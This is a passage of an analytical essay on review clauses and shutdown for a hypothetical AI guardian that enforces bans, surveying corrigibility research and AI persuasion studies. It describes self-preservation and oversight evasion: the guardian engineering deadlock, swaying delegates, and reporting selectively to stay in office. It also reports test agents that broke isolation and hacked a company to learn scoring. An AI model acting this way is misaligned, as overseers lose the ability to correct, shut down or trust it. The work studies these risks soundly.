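The default determines what sort of interference would help the guardian keep a rule. In the hypothetical assembly of 150 delegates, any decision needs 90 votes. Suppose 95 delegates want to end the ban and 55 want to keep it. If the ban continues after a deadlock, the guardian can save it by changing only six minds or keeping six delegates away. If the ban lapses after a deadlock, the guardian has to win over 35 delegates.

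The guardian could also easily cause deadlock discreetly, by proposing a reasonable third option that splits the majority or by delivering a vital report late. Reviewers often deadlock without any help, so nobody could be sure that the guardian had done anything wrong. Under a lapse default, deadlock would end the rules, so a guardian that wanted to keep them would have a reason to see that the reviewers met on time and agreed. It would still have a reason to mislead them about what to agree on, or to forge the result, but people would have a better chance of noticing these bigger interventions.

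A review also resembles a test, and AI systems have already interfered with tests. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate. About 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators quoted by Perez thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

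### Paying a machine to accept defeat

Soares and colleagues call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it or turn it off, despite the incentives that most goals give it to resist. They studied the simplest case, a machine with a shutdown button, and set out five conditions. The machine should shut down when somebody presses the button. It should not try to prevent or cause a button press. It should build other machines only if they obey the button too. If nobody presses the button, it should pursue its ordinary goal.

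The obvious way to get a guardian to honour a vote against it is to reward it for shutting down, but the size of the reward matters. Suppose a guardian values another term at 100 points and its designers award it 20 for stopping if it loses the vote. It has an even chance of losing. Interfering with the vote would cut that chance to 30 per cent but lose it 5 points. If it leaves the vote alone, it expects 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20, or 60 points. It therefore interferes, because it then expects 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 − 5, or 71.

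Raising the award to 140 gives the guardian a reason to lose the vote instead. It expects 120 points if it leaves the vote alone and 123 if it gives up 5 points to raise its chance of losing to 70 per cent. It might also do harm on purpose so that people would vote it out. With these figures, only an award between 75 and 125 removes the incentive to interfere in either direction, and the range would be narrower if interfering took fewer points.

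The philosopher Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, proposed a self-adjusting correction that, whenever the button is pressed, gives the machine whatever it would have expected to gain had nobody pressed it. *Utility indifference*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes the aim as a switch from one goal to another that the machine neither presses nor blocks and tries to keep in working order. A review result could be such a switch, changing the goal from "enforce" to "hand over". Soares and colleagues proved that, in their version, the machine will not give up anything, however small, to change the chance that the button is pressed.

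They also showed that this version fails, because until the button is pressed, the machine behaves exactly as if nobody will ever press it. A guardian built this way would spend nothing on training human inspectors to take over after a lapse. It also wouldn't accept even the slightest inconvenience to ensure that the robots it built would obey a review. This second failure breaks the condition about building other machines, and could be disastrous if the guardian had its own factories.

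A stranger defect arises because the machine's calculations count only the cases in which nobody presses its button. Suppose the machine gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5 points. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, it expects 10, because the coin has landed heads in every case it counts. A guardian with this flaw could arrange for reviewers to dismiss it after every disaster. That might look like accountability, but it would let the guardian take wild risks, since the disasters would no longer count in its calculations.

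Penalties for manipulation do not solve the problem either. Soares and colleagues expected that a machine with something to gain from misleading its programmers would look for methods that the definition of manipulation had missed. They thought it better to build a machine that never looks for such methods. In 2015 they knew of no design that met all five conditions.

### Deferring to reviewers who make mistakes

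A different approach is to leave the machine unsure of what people want. In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. Suppose the robot estimates that its plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 points to the human and a 40 per cent chance of being worth minus 10. Acting at once is worth 2 points on average, and switching off is worth nothing. If the human knows whether the plan is good and stops it only if it is bad, waiting is worth 6 points on average, so the robot waits. It lets the human switch it off because the human's choice depends on information the robot lacks.

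This incentive shrinks as the robot becomes more confident in its plan. If the human makes the wrong choice a tenth of the time, waiting is still worth 5 points in the first case. But if the robot is 95 per cent confident, acting at once is worth 9 points and waiting only 8.5, so it no longer waits. After a century of enforcing a ban, a guardian would have far more data than its reviewers and might be very confident that it was right. Its motive for deference could disappear just as the reviewers began to doubt the ban. Better-informed reviewers would not always help, because giving the human more information can sometimes make the robot less willing to wait, according to a result by Garber and colleagues cited in Nayebi (2025), *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*.

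Deadlock is a further problem for a guardian that reasons only about people's wishes. Under a lapse default, a deadlock can end a ban that most delegates voted to keep, and a guardian that did whatever it thought people preferred would go on enforcing the ban. To honour the result, the guardian would have to follow the lapse clause even when its evidence suggested that people preferred otherwise, and the off-switch game gives it no reason to do that.

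### Shutdown research in 2025 and 2026

In the best-known recent version of the problem, the philosopher Elliott Thornley asks for an agent that shuts down when somebody presses the button, does not try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves that an agent satisfying six fairly modest conditions will reliably interfere with the button whenever it has a preference between what happens if the button is pressed and what happens if it isn't. One condition is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it tampered with the button to get them.

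Thornley's solution is an agent that has preferences only between futures of the same length. It prefers a good ten-year mandate to a bad ten-year mandate but has no preference between ten years and 20. Thornley hopes such an agent would not give up anything to lengthen its term. Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained simple agents to behave this way while collecting coins on a small grid, and got nearly ideal results by their own measures.

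In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that neutrality makes these agents perform worse. In his example, the game ends after two moves unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins, while a neutral agent chooses at random between the short game and the long one. For a guardian, a weak interest in long terms is part of the aim. But it would be a poor way to run a review if the guardian behaved like the agents on the grid and extended its mandate about half the time whenever it could do so without giving anything up.

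Thorstad also doubts that the problem is as hard as Thornley suggests. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An AI that cares about people's wishes might likewise prefer to keep running and still stop on request, because the request is evidence that carrying on would be harmful. In experiments, some current models sometimes avoid being shut down, and clearer instructions usually reduce or end this.

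This is a reasonable reply for an ordinary assistant. It is weaker for a guardian, whose job is to refuse people who want what it forbids. The guardian would have to distinguish a legitimate vote to end the ban from all the demands to end it that it had correctly ignored.

Other researchers have tried ranking the machine's goals so that no amount of success at its task can outweigh disobedience. According to Perez, Benavoli and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that an ordinary scale of value cannot express the rule that disobeying a shutdown command is never permissible. The penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task, so the designer has to put the command strictly above every other objective.

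Nayebi also shows that no single reward can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions in every setting that he considers. He gives the machine five separate goals in order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing its job. He can use finite weights because he caps the value of the job. With such a cap, a guardian would have to treat a lapse that it expected to kill a billion people as a limited loss. Otherwise the loss could outweigh its obedience.

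In Nayebi's simplest model, which has a single round, the AI always waits for permission before acting. A guardian can't ask the reviewers for permission each time somebody starts building a banned machine, so each review would have to grant permission for the whole period until the next. Nayebi extends the guarantee to many rounds and to AIs that create other AIs, but the extended guarantee only limits the probability of failure, and that limit depends on how accurately the AI has learned its goals.

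He also proves that no general procedure can determine whether a system someone has tampered with will ever disobey, though checking a fixed number of steps is feasible. This favours mandates with an end date, because inspectors could in principle certify a guardian's conduct for one term but not forever.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes another method. The machine predicts the long-run reward it would get if it rejected a shutdown signal. It receives that amount whether it accepts or rejects the signal, plus a small bonus for accepting. Because it maximises only its immediate reward, it has no incentive to bring about a signal later. In tests on small grids, this was the only one of the training methods compared that produced the intended behaviour. The tests included no delegates whom the machine could mislead, so they provide little evidence about how a guardian would behave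 before a vote.

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, propose reversing the incentive by giving machines the final goal of being shut down, so that one that escaped human control would switch itself off instead of doing harm. They accept that it might manipulate people into shutting it down, but think this problem is not so serious. Giving a guardian this goal would change the earlier calculation. Under a lapse default, the guardian would gain from deadlock and could end its own mandate by keeping 61 of the 150 delegates from agreeing with the rest.

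Perez concludes that engineers have made real progress on resistance to shutdown but have no robust solution. He therefore wants controls outside the machine that work without its cooperation.

### A persuasive party to the vote

Nayebi's third goal requires every sentence the machine says to be true. The machine could still win the vote by persuading people with true statements, and recent AI systems are better at persuasion than the best humans available.

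*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. They were not told whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

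| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

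The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place, but it produced no statistically clear improvement. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised 21 pence more per person than the control group gave, and professional canvassers raised 7 pence more.

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted very well how persuasive it was. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when a partner was making things up.

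When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The effect on donations had also disappeared after four and a half months.

The participants were paid volunteers discussing topics such as British public policy with strangers. Delegates to a world assembly would have advisers and instructions from their governments, and nobody has tested whether an AI can sway a vote about its own powers. A guardian might be less persuasive than the AI in the experiments, because delegates would know that it had an interest in the result. It might also be more persuasive, because delegates could have relied on its advice for their whole careers. Among people who at first opposed the proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to the AI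 ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to human persuaders. If delegates were anywhere near as easy to persuade, the guardian could win the 35 conversions it needs under a lapse default, and could easily win the six it needs under continuation.

Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that a ban on private conversations between the guardian and delegates would matter most in the last months before a vote, because earlier persuasion would have time to fade. They also suggest that the guardian could answer questions in public, at limited length and with a delay, so that human experts could check and rebut each claim.

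But the guardian could not be completely silent, because it would hold most of the evidence about whether its own limits were working. It could follow every rule about campaigning and still influence the review by choosing, over 25 years, which accidents to report in detail. A LessWrong user, jimrandomh, raised a similar problem in a comment on Althaus (2011), *LINK*, a post about the AI Nanny. Goertzel's test was whether a strong majority would object to an action. The commenter wrote that this depends more on how somebody presents the action than on the action itself, and that the AI could divide an objectionable plan into parts that each looked innocent.

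### Machinery that expires

If nobody can be sure that a guardian would obey a deadline, its makers could build the deadline into equipment that stops working without fresh approval. Programmers have already built expiry into software, and engineers have proposed it for chips.

Ethereum, a network of computers that records transactions in a digital currency, had a rule of this sort from 2015 to 2022. At first the network relied on mining, in which computers race to solve puzzles for the right to add the next block of transactions. Its developers planned to replace mining with a system that used far less electricity, but they feared that miners would refuse to switch. So they added a term to the software, known as the difficulty bomb, that made the puzzles harder. The term doubled every 100,000 blocks, or roughly every two weeks. If nobody changed the software, blocks would arrive more and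 more slowly until the network became almost useless.

The replacement took years longer than planned, and the developers postponed the bomb six times, in October 2017, February 2019, January 2020, August 2021, December 2021 and June 2022. The network abandoned mining in September 2022. The bomb worked as programmed, and before the January 2020 postponement it had raised the average time between blocks from about 13 seconds to about 17. But it bound people only as long as they chose to keep running the old software. Each postponement required the operators to install a new version, and nearly all of them did, because nobody wanted the network to freeze. The bomb stopped them from putting off the question indefinitely, but it could not make them switch before the replacement was ready.

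Zcash, another digital currency, made each release of its original software for running the network shut itself down about 16 weeks after publication, so operators had to install a newer one. This kept old versions with known faults off the network. An operator could still edit the published code to remove the automatic shutdown.

Chips would be harder to alter. James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of small security circuits into each AI processor. Each circuit would check a cryptographically signed licence, and the processor would not work without a valid one. An attacker would have to defeat many of the circuits separately. If a guardian ran on such chips, a review body could issue licences that lasted until the next review. If that review deadlocked, nobody would sign new licences and the chips would stop working.

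For this to work, the guardian must be unable to get unlicensed chips. Goertzel's nanny would have connections to the world's robot factories and could presumably make them. The review body would have to control the supply of chips, and human inspectors would have to look for hidden data centres without relying on the guardian's reports. Anybody who stopped the reviewers from signing, by bombing the building or bribing the keyholders, would also switch the guardian off.

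When a licence expires, a machine stops, but when a ban expires, people may build the machines it covered. If a guardian's chips lose their licences, it stops enforcing every limit at once, including those that all the reviewers wanted to keep. Expiring licences can therefore end the whole mandate, but they are a poor way to end a single limit. Ending one limit requires the guardian to keep running but stop enforcing that rule, which again depends on its obedience.

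Licences could also enforce a limit directly. Suppose every machine able to make engineered viruses needed a new licence each year to run. If the reviewers deadlocked and nobody signed the new licences, the machines would stop, and the limit would hold without a guardian. This would work only for equipment that needs a specialised part from a few manufacturers. A self-copying machine that could make all its own parts would make its successors without the licence lock.

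### The successor that the guardian must prevent

The nanny's instruction to hand over to a more intelligent AI conflicts with its instruction to ban technologies that threaten its other goals. As jimrandomh pointed out in 2011, the more intelligent AI would itself be such a technology, and preparing it to take over would require research and prototypes. The nanny would have to suppress this work for two centuries, even though the work must be finished by the end of that period for the handover to happen.

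A strict reading of the ban makes the handover impossible. If the machine weighs the two instructions against each other, it has considerable freedom. It could allow no research for 199 years and then build the successor itself. It could also hand over to a very slightly more intelligent copy of itself with the same goals, which would satisfy the wording without changing anything. A ban on research would also make Goertzel's fallback, launching the nanny again, more likely.

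Carl Shulman, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-In*, suggested in reply to the comment that the ban should probably cover only "unauthorized/unsupervised advancement". This is the sensible fix, but it doesn't settle who would give the authorisation. If the guardian did, it would control its own replacement. A review body could instead license a few laboratories, limit their computing power, and let the guardian inspect them without giving it a veto. Even then, the guardian would know more than anyone else about the laboratories' safety record, and each alarming report it wrote would help to keep it in office.

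Authorising research takes a vote, so if the reviewers deadlock, the prohibition continues and no successor is developed. If the guardian's mandate also has a fixed end date, that date will arrive with nothing to replace the guardian. The reviewers must then either extend its term or let all the limits it enforces lapse together, and most of them would probably extend it. A guardian whose goals favoured staying in power would therefore gain from deadlock over research at every review before the last, even if its mandate lapsed by default.

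The guardian's successor would also need to honour reviews. Of the conditions Soares and colleagues set in 2015, this is the one the indifference method fails most plainly, because a machine built that way would not give up anything to make its successor obey. Nayebi's guarantee extends to machines that the first one creates, within the limits of his model. Goertzel's successor would be more intelligent than the nanny, so the nanny might be unable to tell whether the successor would accept a vote against it. The people living under the successor could not safely find out by holding such a vote.

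## Which mistake costs more, and can a default guard against both?

Even if the guardian obeys every review, a deadlock can produce the wrong result. A lapse default may end a limit that people still need, and a continuation default may preserve one that no longer does any good. Madison recognised both dangers in 1790, when he wrote that anarchy might follow if laws expired and oppression might follow if nobody could repeal them. He did not estimate how much worse one was than the other, but the choice of default for a guardian's limits depends largely on that difference.

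### How likely must the danger be?

In the invented example of a ban on self-copying machines, suppose that ending the ban while the machines are still dangerous is 100 points worse than keeping it. Once the machines have become harmless, keeping the ban is 1 point worse than ending it for each interval between reviews, because people go without whatever the machines would have made.

If the probability that the ban is still necessary is *p*, letting it lapse has an expected loss of 100*p*, and continuing it for one interval has an expected loss of 1 − *p*. Continuing it has the lower expected loss when *p* is more than 1 in 101, or about 1 per cent.

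This assumes that the next review will end a needless ban. If needless bans last ten intervals on average, keeping one does 10 points of harm, and the reviewers should continue the ban only if *p* is above 10/110, or about 9 per cent.

| Average life of a needless limit | Continue if the chance that it is necessary exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 interval | 1% |
| 10 intervals | 9% |
| 25 intervals | 20% |
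| 100 intervals | 50% |

The case for continuing a limit after a deadlock is therefore strongest when people can easily end it later. Requiring three-quarters of the votes for repeal, as the whaling commission does, weakens that case, even if the drafter chose continuation because the danger is grave.

A 1 per cent threshold is also very easy to meet. Nobody could honestly put the danger of an untested machine much below that, and the ban prevents the tests that might lower the estimate. A period without accidents under a limit does not help much either. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers relaxing a limit on AI when few AI-related accidents occur, but regards a good record under the limit as weak evidence about what would happen without it. He also warns that somebody who wanted to keep the limit could cause accidents on purpose.

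### Mistakes that nobody can undo

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, about whether to develop a piece of wild land. The owner can leave the land alone now and develop it later, but cannot restore it once it is developed. Arrow and Fisher showed that an owner who expects to learn more should require more than a positive average return before developing, even if he does not mind risk. The extra value of keeping the choice open is called option value.

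Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that self-copying machines are now safe. Ending the ban gains 10 points if they are safe and loses 30 if they are not, so ending it now gains 8 − 6, or 2 points, on average. Suppose also that research will settle the question by the next review, and that waiting until then would reduce the gain from safe machines to 9 points. If the reviewers wait and end the ban only if the machines prove safe, the average gain is 0.8 × 9, or 7.2 points, which is 5.2 points more than ending it now.

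Waiting has this value only if the reviewers learn something in the meantime and can act on it. Suppose that, even after good news, they have only a one in four chance of finding the votes to end the ban, and that otherwise the ban lasts forever. Waiting is then worth 1.8 points, less than ending the ban at once. Arrow and Fisher's argument counts against any irreversible step, and under a strict enough review clause, continuing a ban may be one.

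Some effects of a lapse may be irreversible. Reviewers can vote a limit back into force, and no government seems to have taxed downloads during the WTO's early lapses. But reviewers cannot recall self-copying machines released during a lapse or make people forget a published design. Even a short lapse could allow this, because people can prepare for a date they know in advance. Finke expects AI developers who are confident that a limit will expire to spend its last months getting ready, so enforcers might have to restrict the preparations too.

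Keeping a needless limit also does some permanent harm. If a ban on altering viruses delays a vaccine by 25 years, ending the ban does not bring back the people who died in the meantime. The rule itself is easier to reverse, at least in principle. But bad laws usually weaken through neglect, and an effective guardian would keep enforcing its rules, so a needless limit would probably last longer under a guardian than as an ordinary law.

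In his Forethought essay, MacAskill lists temporary commitments under the heading of keeping options open. They work well for decisions such as who may own an asteroid, where a commitment with no end date could shut out later generations. But letting a ban on a weapon that could kill everyone expire could close off more options than renewing it.

### Ten reviews in a row

Suppose reviewers have a 20 per cent chance of deadlocking at each review, and the limit lapses by default if they do. Its chance of surviving ten reviews is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. Now suppose the limit continues after a deadlock, and the reviewers have a 10 per cent chance of voting to repeal it at each review. Its chance of surviving ten reviews is then 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent.

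| Reviews so far | Survival under a lapse default, 20% chance of deadlock | Survival under a continuation default, 10% chance of repeal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% |
| 3 | 51% | 73% |
| 5 | 33% | 59% |
| 10 | 11% | 35% |

Neither default looks good over ten reviews, which take 250 years if reviewers meet every 25 years. If the danger lasts throughout, deadlock ends the protection in 89 per cent of cases under the lapse default. To give a limit a 90 per cent chance of surviving all ten reviews, its drafters would have to keep the risk of deadlock at each one to about 1 per cent. If the danger disappears at the start and the limit stays in force by default, a 10 per cent chance of repeal at each review leaves a 35 per cent chance that the limit still applies after 250 years. A needless limit then lasts ten intervals on average, and the 9 per cent threshold is based on that figure.

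The table treats reviews as independent, but real assemblies differ in how prone they are to deadlock. Suppose half of all assemblies never deadlock and the other half deadlock 40 per cent of the time. The average is still 20 per cent, but about half of the limits survive ten reviews, because the assemblies that never deadlock lose none. If repeal is impossible for half of all limits and has a 20 per cent chance at each review for the rest, 55 per cent survive ten reviews instead of 35. Because some limits then never end, the average life of a needless limit becomes infinite, and the calculation of the 9 per cent threshold no longer works.

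The probabilities also depend on the default. The bargaining models in an earlier section suggest that reviewers who fear a lapse will usually try harder to agree, so deadlock may be less likely under a lapse default than under continuation.

### What the sums leave out

A banned technology might have prevented a disaster. Suppose that in each interval there is a 5 per cent chance of a natural epidemic that does 100 points of harm and that only the banned virus research could have stopped. A needless ban then does an average of 6 points of harm per interval instead of 1. If needless bans last ten intervals, the reviewers should continue the ban only if the chance that it is necessary exceeds 60 in 160, or about 38 per cent.

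Proposals for halting AI give up benefits of this sort. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. They are members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity. They accept that their treaty would give up beneficial AI, impose costs on industry and create some openings for authoritarian government, but they think the current AI race is riskier on each count that matters most, including authoritarianism.

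The figure of 100 points for a wrong lapse applies only if the harm is certain to follow. If there is only a 30 per cent chance that anybody releases the machines before the reviewers restore the ban, the average harm from a wrong lapse is 30 points. The threshold for continuing the ban then rises to about 3 per cent if a needless ban lasts one interval and to 25 per cent if it lasts ten.

Economists often give future losses less weight than present ones. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, with reviews every 25 years and a 10 per cent chance of repeal at each, the loss from a needless ban falls from 10 points to about 1.75 in today's terms, and the threshold falls to 1.7 per cent. Discounting therefore strengthens the case for continuing almost any limit, but it does so by giving little weight to people born later, whom Jefferson wanted to protect.

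A more radical objection concerns how good the future might be without the limit. In *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill suggests, with figures close to his own views, that humanity has a more than 80 per cent chance of surviving this century, but that the future would then be less than 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one. On these numbers, raising that value from 10 to 12.5 per cent would be worth as much as removing the 20 per cent risk of not surviving.

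Suppose a limit would last forever, and the future under it would be worth 10 per cent of the best feasible one. If the limit is necessary, letting it lapse loses that 10 per cent. If it is needless, and ending it would let people build a future worth 20 per cent, keeping it also loses 10 per cent of the best feasible value. The two mistakes are then equally bad, so the reviewers should keep the limit only if it is more likely than not to be necessary. MacAskill's estimates rest on contestable moral judgements, and few limits would hold the whole future back that far. But a drafter who assumes that a wrong lapse is 100 times as bad as a needless limit is also making a judgement about how much better life could be without the limit.

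### Would the reviewers choose the limit afresh?

Reviewers may overrate a limit simply because they have always lived under it. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, call this status quo bias and cite a survey of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with the more reliable supply, 60 per cent preferred what they had, and about 6 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service. In the other group, 58 per cent preferred what they had, and about 6 per cent chose the more reliable service.

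Bostrom and Ord's test for status quo bias applies to anything that can go up or down. Someone who thinks that raising it and lowering it would both be bad has to explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side. Only a few of the many possible levels are better than their neighbors, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were.

MIRI's draft treaty sets a quantity of this kind by prohibiting the training of any AI system with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. One could ask a reviewer who opposes raising this cap tenfold whether she would lower it tenfold. Scher and colleagues chose the number cautiously, because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and they expect negotiators to revisit it. If the cap had stood for 30 years, its age alone would be no reason to think it was right.

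Bostrom and Ord defend enhancing human intelligence, but they accept that some defenders of the status quo can pass the reversal test. One good reply is that changing would take too much money or effort. The United States, for example, keeps its customary units although few people doubt that the metric system is better. For most limits, changing a number would take little money or effort, and only once.

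A reply based on risk is more convincing for a doomsday technology. Leaving things alone may be prudent if the possible gains from a change are small and the possible losses huge. Bostrom and Ord answer that uncertainty alone favours neither side, since a change may also turn out better than expected. Defenders of a ban on self-copying machines could still show that the possible losses from loosening it are far larger than the gains. But if a slightly looser ban would risk catastrophe, a slightly tighter one would presumably make people safer. To defend the existing ban against both changes, its defenders must also estimate what people would lose if it were tightened.

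Bostrom and Ord concede that the test is less informative about large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a peak than a narrow one. Reviewers could therefore use it to decide how strict a limit should be. It is less useful for choosing between keeping a limit as it is and ending it, the only two results a simple default allows.

In a second version of the test, an outside event has already moved the quantity. In Bostrom and Ord's story, a poison in the water supply causes mild brain damage, and people offset it with a permanent gene therapy that makes them cleverer. Years later the poison starts to disappear. Nobody would keep poisoning the water to stop people becoming cleverer than before, which suggests that the therapy would have been a good idea even without the poison.

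The story has a parallel in the ban on altering viruses. Suppose a new disease appears, and the reviewers exempt vaccine research until people are as well protected as before. When the disease dies out, hardly anyone would want to destroy the new vaccines to return protection to its earlier level. That suggests the exemption would have been worth having from the start. The parallel is imperfect because the research might also release a dangerous virus, but supporters of the ban would still have a specific argument to answer.

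### Designs between lapse and continuation

A review clause can respond to a deadlock by briefly extending the limit and requiring another vote before applying one of the two simple defaults. If each vote has an independent 20 per cent chance of deadlock, two in a row will fail 4 per cent of the time. A limit's chance of surviving ten reviews then rises from 11 per cent with one vote per review to 66 per cent with up to two, and 92 per cent with up to three. However, the votes are unlikely to be independent. If half of the first deadlocks persisted into the second vote, the chance of survival with up to two votes would be only 35 per cent.

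New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, used a version of this design. It ran for ten years and allowed an extension of up to five. As Finke recounts, the two governments agreed to the extension, Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has now expired. An extension gives reviewers more time but does not remove the reason they disagree. In 2026 Congress passed two short extensions of Section 702 and then let the power lapse. Reviewers who know that a second vote will follow may also take the first less seriously.

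Another design would let a guardian's limits continue after a deadlock while its mandate lapsed, so that nobody would have to live indefinitely under an enforcer the reviewers no longer trusted. Britain has treated its army in a similar way since 1689. The special laws that let commanders discipline soldiers expire unless Parliament renews them, originally every year and now through an act every five years with annual approval in between, while the ordinary criminal law continues without renewal.

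The weakness is that the limits depend on the mandate. If the mandate comes up for review every 50 years and each review has a 5 per cent chance of deadlock, there is a 19 per cent chance that the guardian stops enforcing all the limits within 200 years. The founders could reverse the two defaults, so that limits lapse and the mandate continues, but repeated deadlocks could then leave a very powerful machine in place with no limits to enforce. The British example also suggests that renewal becomes a formality when ending the enforcer would be intolerable, since Members of Parliament do not seriously consider leaving the army without discipline.

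Under South Africa's constitution, a state of emergency lasts 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of the members, and every later one needs 60 per cent. This suits a danger that normally fades, but if the danger lasts, the higher threshold makes an accidental lapse more likely at every later review. It also gives governments a reason to use other powers instead. During the Covid pandemic, South Africa's government declared a state of disaster under a different law, and a minister extended it month by month for about two years without any vote in the Assembly.

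A drafter who worried more about needless limits could make repeal easier at each review. In the assembly of 150 delegates, repeal might take 90 votes at the first review, 85 at the second, 80 at the third and 76 from then on. If 80 delegates consistently wanted to end the ban, they would fail twice and succeed at the third review. The founders would get strong protection at first, and their advantage over later generations would gradually disappear. But opponents who could win by waiting would have no reason to compromise. In 1996 Pope John Paul II changed the rules so that, after roughly 30 failed ballots, cardinals could elect a pope by a simple majority instead of two-thirds. A bare majority could then have held out for its own candidate, and Benedict XVI restored the two-thirds rule in 2007.

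The reviewers could also refer a deadlock to another body, as the US constitution required in the election of 1800. Thomas Jefferson and Aaron Burr each received 73 electoral votes, so the choice went to the House of Representatives, where each state delegation had one vote. The House itself deadlocked 35 times before electing Jefferson on 17 February 1801, about two weeks before the outgoing president's term ended. Many of its members belonged to the party that had just lost the election.

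Finke considers referring the question to a council of experts. The council might estimate the chance of catastrophe with and without a limit on AI and end the limit if it made little difference. Governments might resent losing the decision and refuse to join such an agreement, since they could weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the experts, or be more or less cautious overall. The council could instead judge whether researchers had passed a specific test, but such tests can mislead. In one of Finke's examples, testers spent about 3,000 hours on paid attacks against an AI system, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

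Putting pressure on the reviewers leaves the limit unchanged. After Pope Clement IV died in 1268, the cardinals meeting at Viterbo took almost three years to choose his successor, Gregory X, although the townspeople locked them in, reduced their food and took the roof off the building. In 1274 Gregory added pressure to the election rules. After three days the cardinals would get only one dish at each meal, and after five more days only bread, water and wine. They would also lose their church income while they deliberated. The next election, in January 1276, took one day.

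This is close to the penalty described earlier, which falls only on the reviewers and leaves everybody else protected. But the people under pressure also controlled the rule. Later in 1276 Pope Adrian V suspended it, long vacancies returned, and the cardinals took 27 months to fill one that began in 1292. Pressure also works poorly on delegates who follow instructions from home, because their government can hold out indefinitely while they live on bread. And it favors the side with the hardier delegates, whether or not they are right about the limit.

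### What proposals for limiting AI provide

International law has default rules for ending a treaty that contains no clause about its end. Finke quotes the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, under which a treaty can end at any time if all its parties consent. A party can usually leave a treaty that has no exit clause only if the parties meant to allow this or the nature of the treaty implies it. A founding treaty for a guardian that did not mention its duration would therefore continue by default, and ending it would require the consent of every government in the agreement.

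Finke also examined earlier agreements on weapons and the environment, including New START, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement on climate change. None stated conditions under which the parties would treat its purpose as achieved and end it. Most of their exit clauses dealt with a single government leaving. But the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships, was to continue after an initial term until any one party gave two years' notice, and then end for everybody. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended two years later.

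The best-known recent call for a limit on AI sets conditions for lifting the limit but no date. The October 2025 statement, quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports going ahead. Lasting disagreement among scientists would therefore keep the ban in place. The statement doesn't specify who would judge whether either condition has been met, which is understandable in a single sentence meant to attract signatures. A treaty based on it would need to settle how many scientists make a consensus and whether public support would be measured by opinion polls or a vote.

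The first phase of *A Narrow Path*, a plan published in October 2024, consists of national laws and institutions meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. That figure is an estimate of how long the measures would hold if governments carried them out properly, not an expiry date. The founder of the campaign group ControlAI wrote in Persuasion in June 2026 that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could make the resources for building superintelligence too modest to monitor, perhaps within a few years. A limit could then stop working while still formally in force.

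Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four co-authors prefer to slow AI development. Their plan would spread it over "maybe a decade or so", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would have governments hold a review conference at least once a year.

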